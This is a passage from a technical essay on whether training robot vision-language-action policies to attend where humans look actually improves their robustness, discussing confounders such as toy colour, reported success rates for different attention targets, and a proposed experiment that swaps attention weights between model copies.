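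The masks also hurt performance when the hospital did not predict the disease in the training data. In that case, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 and ActDiff only 0.63. An engineer who suspects the wrong confounder and trains with masks could therefore make a working policy worse.

A changed colour or texture on the right object is a clear case of a fault without a separate location. Suppose a policy scores the toy by

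$$f = w_s s + w_k k$$

where $s$ is a signal from the toy's shape and $k$ a signal from its green paint. Both signals come from the same pixels and both are 1 in training, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the demonstrations. A policy with all its weight on the paint will fail when its owner buys a red toy. Its map is already bright on the toy, and a penalty on everything else changes nothing. A score such as the Nuisance Mass Ratio, which counts how much of a map lies on irrelevant things, would give this policy a perfect result. Demonstrations with toys of several colours would address the fault directly.

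The lamp test in ActGaze fits this account, since the lamp changed how the LEGO bricks themselves looked and the extra attention to them brought no benefit. With 20 runs per policy, the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Separating the map from the benefit

The study closest to a test of the causal claim is GazeAct, which trained π0.5 with several targets for its attention. These are the average success rates over six tasks, with familiar and changed scenes combined:

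| Target | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| The same attention on every patch | 49.5% |
| Attention on the centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by another network | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |

The gain depends on where the target is, not just on adding an attention loss. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues trained the gaze head without the blurring tests, its map became almost uniform, and training the policy's attention towards that map reduced success to 37.5% on two tasks, compared with 92.5% for the full method.

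But these alternatives are not neutral. A uniform target pulls attention away from objects the policy needs, so it shows that bad guidance does harm. A better comparison would keep the shape of each gaze map but move it to a different random place in every frame.

In the same six tasks, raising the guidance weight $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered success from 73.5% to 58.0%, and a weight of 10 lowered it to 38.0%. Pani and Yang found a similar decline in simulation. A larger weight should bring attention closer to human gaze, though neither study reports whether it did. If it did, beyond some point performance fell as attention moved closer to gaze, perhaps because the guidance loss began to interfere with learning the movements.

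Even with well-placed targets, a gain in robustness would not show that the change in attention caused it, because training on the targets changes the whole network. The training might improve the encoder's features for small objects and move the attention only as a side effect. A map can also change without any change in the policy's behavior. For example, adding the same image-dependent amount to every logit can change a logit's saliency map but leaves the action probabilities the same.

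To test directly whether the attention itself improves robustness, researchers could train several copies of one VLA with gaze targets and several without, using the same demonstrations. They would then run a gaze-trained copy in changed scenes, replacing its attention weights at every step with those that a copy trained without gaze targets computes for the same images. The benefit comes from the attention if the success rate falls to that of the copies trained without gaze targets, and from elsewhere in the network if the policy keeps its advantage.

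The replacement itself might damage the policy, so the researchers should also swap in weights from another gaze-trained copy as a control, which ought to do little harm. They should also try giving an ordinary policy the attention of a gaze-trained one. The copies all start from the same pretrained model, so their layers should correspond closely enough to be exchanged. If a policy fails because someone repainted the toy, the exchange should make no difference, because both kinds of copy would already attend to the toy.
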